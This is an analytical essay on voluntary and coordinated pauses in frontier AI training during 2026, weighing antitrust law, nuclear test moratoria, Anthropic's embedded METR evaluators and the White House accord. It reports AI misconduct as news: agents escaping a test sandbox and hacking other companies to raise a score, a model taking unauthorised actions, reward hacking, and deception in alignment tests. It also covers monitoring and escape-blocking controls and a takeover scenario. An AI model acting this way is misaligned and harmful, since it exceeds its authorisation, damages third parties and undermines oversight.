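American competition law treats one lab's decision to pause differently from an agreement among labs to pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output without considering the reasons for it. A company that stops training on its own has made no agreement. Felstead concludes that voluntary pauses, in which each lab makes its own decision under public pressure, raise little legal concern.

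The features that would make a joint pause reliable also increase the legal risk, because a commitment to stop, a duty to notify the others, inspections and penalties would all help to prove that an agreement existed. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a lab pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and the others then pause work on similar models. A court might treat a formal agreement to do this as an illegal limit on output. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would give the labs a better defence, but one lab's failed test would still hold back another's products.

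Safety might not be an acceptable defense under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a safety argument about frontier AI because the possible harm is so large. But a company's lawyers would also have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages, and that state attorneys general could sue whatever the federal government said.

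A lab would therefore face less legal risk by following something close to Osgood's original procedure, announcing a step and taking it without waiting for a promise, than by following the later advice to speak privately to a rival first. Governments can hold secret talks about restraint, but competitors who did the same would create evidence for a lawsuit. The proposed private channel between chief executives would probably need legal protection first.

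### Governments that can compel the others

No authority could order Washington and Moscow to stop testing, but Congress could order most of the leading AI labs to stop, because they are American. Felstead notes that such a law would also largely remove the competition-law problem, because companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring. He considers it the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

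A lone pause could therefore succeed even if no rival followed willingly. It might mainly influence legislators, and the nuclear record is more encouraging on this point. The Soviet halts that preceded the American ones of 1958 and 1992 worked mainly by strengthening people who already wanted the American government to stop testing.

Supporters of the test moratoria had a simple demand and a danger that the public understood. Fallout had frightened voters for years before 1958, and by 1992 the Soviet Union had collapsed. A lab that paused in mid-2026 would have had to persuade a government that, by Anthropic's own account, prioritized competitiveness. American lawmakers also have no power over Chinese labs, so even if a pause persuaded Congress, the United States would still have to decide whether to stop before China did.

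## What AI labs did from July to December 2026 and how rivals responded

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter warning that automated AI research might move faster than anyone could understand or control. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. They did not offer to slow down themselves, but asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, because each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

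John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that the letter helped establish common knowledge that coordination might become necessary. He added that he would like the labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government became involved. Such common knowledge would be useful if the labs are in an assurance game. But signing required no sacrifice, so an executive who meant to race could also have signed.

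OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter within hours, so it was less of a staff revolt than it may look. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios.

### Two halts after two sets of accidents

Both companies paused some of their training that summer. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a locked test environment and reached the internet. They had broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training. The company paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

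At the start of September, Anthropic revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents reported in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test run by Britain's AI Security Institute.

Neither company seems to have announced its halt beforehand. Their descriptions also omit details such as how much computing stood idle and whether researchers continued smaller experiments. Rivals could hardly have matched Anthropic's halt while it lasted, because they did not know about it. The halts were closer to a factory stopping a production line after an accident. They had none of the advance notice, stated policy or open invitation that Osgood called for.

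The dates give little evidence that Anthropic halted in response to OpenAI, even though OpenAI's halt became public first. Anthropic had been paused for several weeks by the beginning of September, so it must have stopped by about the middle of August, at roughly the same time as OpenAI. Each company had also had its own accident, and the two accidents had similar causes. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 had kept believing it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet. Redwood Research, an outside group that OpenAI brought in, concluded that OpenAI's agents had been chasing a higher score and were not pursuing a longer-term scheme.

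Both companies partly blamed the environments they used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward and can learn to cheat if cheating is rewarded. If the training was causing bad behavior, each lab had a reason to stop it even without competitors.

Some people in the industry credited the July letter with the halts. Roon, a popular commentator whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, wondered whether the halts were a success for the letter, but added that next time the labs should act before an accident. The letter may have made it easier to admit publicly to a halt. OpenAI's disclosure probably did the same for Anthropic, because a company is less exposed in saying it stopped when its closest rival has just stopped too. Nolan observed that the two companies seemed to be competing over which was more attentive to safety, while trying not to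 slow down so much that they lost customers.

That falls short of reciprocation, and the most likely explanation is that both labs were responding to the same kind of accident. The halts show that a leading lab can stop part of its training for a few weeks without obvious damage to its position. They are much weaker evidence of what happens to a lab that stops alone, because the two labs stopped at nearly the same time.

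Both labs used the period to tighten their controls. OpenAI introduced monitoring meant to alert its staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and to stop the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, and cut most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, called the halts a good first step but thought serious preventive controls were still missing. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of case-by-case decisions.

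### Anthropic's commitment of 12 September

Amodei (2026) set out a plan for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September and gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helped to build its own successors. He also feared that, within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same faults as those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

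Amodei had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two spent making models follow human intentions could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's.
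2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed unilaterally to the first step and called on governments to require it of the other labs. Amodei compared these embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would check whether a lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models.

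This initiative was unilateral, but it concerned verification rather than a pause in training. A lab can admit evaluators while training faster than ever, and Amodei stated that pacing "does not mean halting model training". The initiative does address an obstacle Anthropic identified in June, when it said it would expect to slow or pause only if rivals verifiably did the same. Someone has to build a way to check first, and a lab that admits evaluators can show the others how it might work.

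The commitment also met Osgood's requirement for a clear invitation better than the summer halts had, because a rival could see what would count as a reply. But Amodei wanted governments to compel that reply, whereas Osgood wanted it to be voluntary. A law would be more reliable, but compliance with it would reveal little about what the other labs wanted.

### Nine hours of agreement

The heads of three rival labs endorsed the essay the same day. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the essay appeared at 10 a.m. in Washington, and an hour later Elon Musk, whose lab xAI had become SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right". At 12.30 p.m. Altman agreed that the labs needed to pace frontier AI development. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said that the essay pointed in the right direction but that the details needed work.

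Musk's agreement was the most informative, because he had not joined the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown, while Altman had been talking about the need for pacing since July. None of the three gave up anything by posting. Berkowitz noted that it was still unclear whether the labs agreed on what oversight or slowness meant.

Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Giving up a planned share sale might be costly, but it doesn't slow the training of models. Within three weeks, the press reported that OpenAI wanted at least $30 billion from private investors.

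David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, was not persuaded. Berkowitz reported that Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic that night to slow down voluntarily before any government required it. If they did not, Sacks wrote, it would be clear that their talk of pacing was either an election-season "psyop" or a "bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to obtain rules that would protect the largest companies from competition.

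Sacks may have meant this mainly as a taunt, but his test was reasonable. It is close to Kydd's standard for a reassuring gesture. A company that wanted only favourable rules would happily write essays and sign letters, but it would be much less willing to hold back a model.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

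- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The companies also promised to keep their models from hacking into systems and to meet regularly to agree on standards. Mascellino lists no limit on the pace of development among the terms. The accord creates no legal duties, although it acknowledges that governments might later make the measures law. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

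In Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Amodei calls the accord only "a start", while Sacks says the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Sacks had demanded a voluntary slowdown seventeen days earlier, but the agreement he welcomed did not include one. On the day of the signing, OpenAI also presented a large set of new products meant to make AI more capable and more independent in everyday use.

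The third layer is the closest that rivals came to replying to Anthropic's commitment. Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. The resemblance is loose, because an outside auditor might come once a year and read what the company provides, while an embedded team can look around for itself. Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules for them, found a large gap here and asks who audits the auditors (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*).

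It is doubtful that the other companies promised outside audits because Anthropic had gone first. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their test environments, and the midterm elections were five weeks away. Members of Congress wanted action, and Senator Bernie Sanders was proposing to ban the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. The other companies therefore had good reasons to promise something in September even without Anthropic's example, though its essay may have influenced what they promised.

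### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic began to carry out its promise within five weeks. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, tests frontier models. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also working as evaluators, and Anthropic was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

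The six members of the METR team can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff, with company hardware and a place to work, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) described the access as permanent when Amodei first committed to it.

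Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions. However, Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive details, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

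The assessment was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. In August Anthropic had said publicly that the effect was significant but had not yet reached a factor of two. In its private report, the company had put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

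METR disagreed with Anthropic on another point the same day. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

Seven weeks before these findings appeared, the blogger SE Gyges predicted that the arrangement would not work. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that METR has too few staff and lacks independence, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges thought METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the rules that accountants must follow.

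The November reports answer part of this criticism, since a captured evaluator would hardly have contradicted the company on how fast it was moving. The staff shortage may also ease, as METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But Gyges was right about authority. Unlike a bank supervisor, whom the bank cannot remove, METR works inside Anthropic only as long as Anthropic allows it, and it can't order the company to stop anything.

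The redactions are a more serious problem for pacing than the friendships are. A rival deciding whether to follow Anthropic would want to know when Anthropic started a training run, how much computing it used and whether it stopped when it said it had. In its October update, Anthropic gave compute and training information as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to publish. METR could still confirm in general terms that the company had kept a promise to wait. That might be enough for a rival that trusts METR, but a suspicious one would have to accept METR's conclusion without most of the evidence.

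A rival could respond by letting in outside evaluators on the same terms, but it is not clear that any has. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look into the July breach, an investigation that covers one incident and ends when they report. Google, Meta and xAI promised independent evaluation when they signed the accord, but none of them is known to have given continuing access to a team like METR's.

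### A delay of six weeks and a wait of fourteen days

Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), on 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. He proposed five principles for American law on frontier AI: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He also listed steps that Anthropic had taken without waiting for a law.

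Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. The company wanted time to improve its alignment work and to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said that no security incident or credible fear of one had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

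This was the first slowdown in 2026 that a leading lab presented as a precaution, and in that respect it was what Roon had asked for in September. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be almost half of it.

How much Anthropic gave up is harder to judge. Outsiders do not know the original schedule, and many technical projects slip by six weeks for reasons unrelated to restraint. Researchers can keep improving their methods while a training run waits, and may recover part of the delay when it starts. Even a lab that cared only about winning would want to protect its weights from theft, so it too would have accepted some of the delay. Anthropic had also just introduced two new models, which makes its pause less convincing than one just before a launch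 would have been. The same was true of Khrushchev's decree of March 1958, which followed a series of nuclear tests.

The other step is an experimental wait. Each time Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Suppose a lab finishes such a model every 60 days, and each one makes capabilities research 20 per cent faster than its predecessor did. With the wait, researchers would use the older model for 14 of every 60 days and lose roughly 4 per cent of the progress they would otherwise have made. Amodei described the wait as a small first step towards a speed limit. The wait's main value is probably as a trial of a rule that governments could lengthen later.

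METR's six evaluators are well placed to check both steps, if Anthropic lets them report what they find. Until they report, the public has to rely mainly on Amodei's own statements.

Amodei relies on example as well as legislation to move his rivals. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few of these conversations, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This pressure from recruits resembles the pressure on Eisenhower in 1958, which came from third parties whose good opinion he needed. It could well spread embedded evaluators or published risk reports, which don't require a lab to give up its position. It is less likely to spread delays, because many of these recruits also want to work at the lab with the best model.

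### What changed in the race

The companies' statements look much more alike than their actions do.

| Company | Agreed in words | Opened up to inspection | Slowed down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July letter, two essays, accord | METR team since October, plus SecureBio and Accenture | Halted some training for several weeks; delayed the next model by at least six |
| OpenAI | July letter, Altman's post, accord | Outside reviews of the July breach | Halted some training for two weeks; shelved one model |
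| Google | Hassabis's post, accord | Promised outside evaluation | Nothing known |
| xAI | Musk's post, accord | Promised outside evaluation | Nothing known |
| Meta | Accord | Promised outside evaluation | Nothing known |

On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and the Journal described more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI gave up some sales by cancelling the release, which makes the decision better evidence of caution than Altman's post. In November the company wrote that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

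OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 was not obviously a response to Anthropic. OpenAI said it was applying its own standards, and after the July breach, another badly behaved model would have been a legal and commercial danger to the company. Holding back a release also differs from holding back training, because the developers could use what they had learned from GPT-6.1 in the next version. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited only weeks.

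Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 the same month. According to ARC Prize, which runs the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, frontier models scored under 1 per cent when it launched the test in March. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 70 per cent on the standard setup, and 100 per cent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Progress might have been faster without the halts, but no slowdown was visible from outside.

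Google DeepMind shows most clearly the gap between what labs said about slowing down and how fast they moved. Hassabis had endorsed Amodei's essay in September. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief, said that AI systems' help in building their successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported. Amodei had given this as his first reason for slowing down.

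It is too early to say whether another lab will match the delay that Amodei revealed on 30 November. In 1958 the American government took almost five months to make an offer after the Soviet halt, so a few days of silence from the other labs mean very little. A rival would also need time to work out how long the delay would last.

### Too self-serving or too small

Sacks's suspicion has some logic. A requirement for embedded evaluators would be easiest to meet for the company that already had them, and large labs can afford audits more easily than small ones. Amodei has complained that people accuse Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture whenever it asks for regulation.

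His November proposals are a better defence than complaining. He wants federal law to set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. He also opposes any weakening of companies' liability for the harm they cause, and argues that complying with AI law should not protect them from lawsuits. A company seeking mainly to protect itself would probably have asked for the opposite on both points. The six-week delay also counts in his favour, although if favourable rules were worth billions to Anthropic, the delay might be worth accepting to get them.

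Other critics believe Anthropic means what it says but is doing far too little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the company's safety standard "woefully inadequate", though he supports much of the legislation it wants. Amodei argues that Anthropic must stay near the front to pull the others towards better practices. Mowshowitz replies that by racing, Anthropic also pushes the others to race, and that this isn't worth it if the practices they copy are not good enough. He points out that Amodei admits a company can set an example from second place.

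Amodei answers that stopping is neither possible nor desirable. He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people could not build it safely. That promise depends entirely on the company's own judgment, and Karnofsky had already described how hard it is for a lab to reach such a conclusion about its own models.

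The disagreement is therefore mostly about how dangerous the next few models will be. If moderate care is enough, evaluators, audits and occasional delays of a few weeks are a sensible start. Otherwise, the second half of 2026 brought agreement but too little restraint. METR's finding that Anthropic's research was going about twice as fast gives the second view some support, because a few weeks' delay offsets little of that speedup.

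### China and the size of the lead

The labs that acted in these months were all American, including the six signatories of the accord. No Chinese lab is known to have joined the calls for pacing or announced a halt of its own. Berkowitz wrote in September that "no one in China" was having a similar moment. Chinese companies had no comparable accident to explain in public and were catching up, so they would have seen a slowdown as an American problem and a chance to gain ground.

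Amodei accepts that this limits what American labs can do. He wrote in September that if they slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. American labs pacing on their own therefore can't gain more time than that lead. Suppose they would reach some dangerous level of capability in January and Chinese labs would reach it eight months later. The Americans could delay for up to eight months and still arrive first, whether they stopped for a while or worked more slowly throughout. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but Axios reported in the summer that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, were closing the gap.

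There are only a few ways around this. Chinese labs may be learning from American models, in which case slower American progress would slow them too, though nobody knows by how much. The United States could lengthen its lead by restricting exports of advanced chips, which Amodei supports. Or the two governments could agree to slow down together.

The last two are difficult to combine because doing so mixes conciliation with bargaining from strength, which Osgood warned against. Chinese officials could easily see an American proposal to slow down together as an attempt to preserve an advantage while Washington tries to keep Chinese labs short of chips. American officials saw Gorbachev's halt in much the same way in 1985. Amodei would reply that without export controls the American labs could not risk slowing down at all.

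The two governments have begun with a smaller measure, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The White House took steps to set it up during a Chinese state visit in September, and Amodei welcomed it. A hotline does not slow either side down, and the one that Washington and Moscow agreed on in June 1963 did not either. But an AI hotline would let each side hear about the other's accidents, and in 2026 accidents led American labs to stop training, which their rivals' example had not done.
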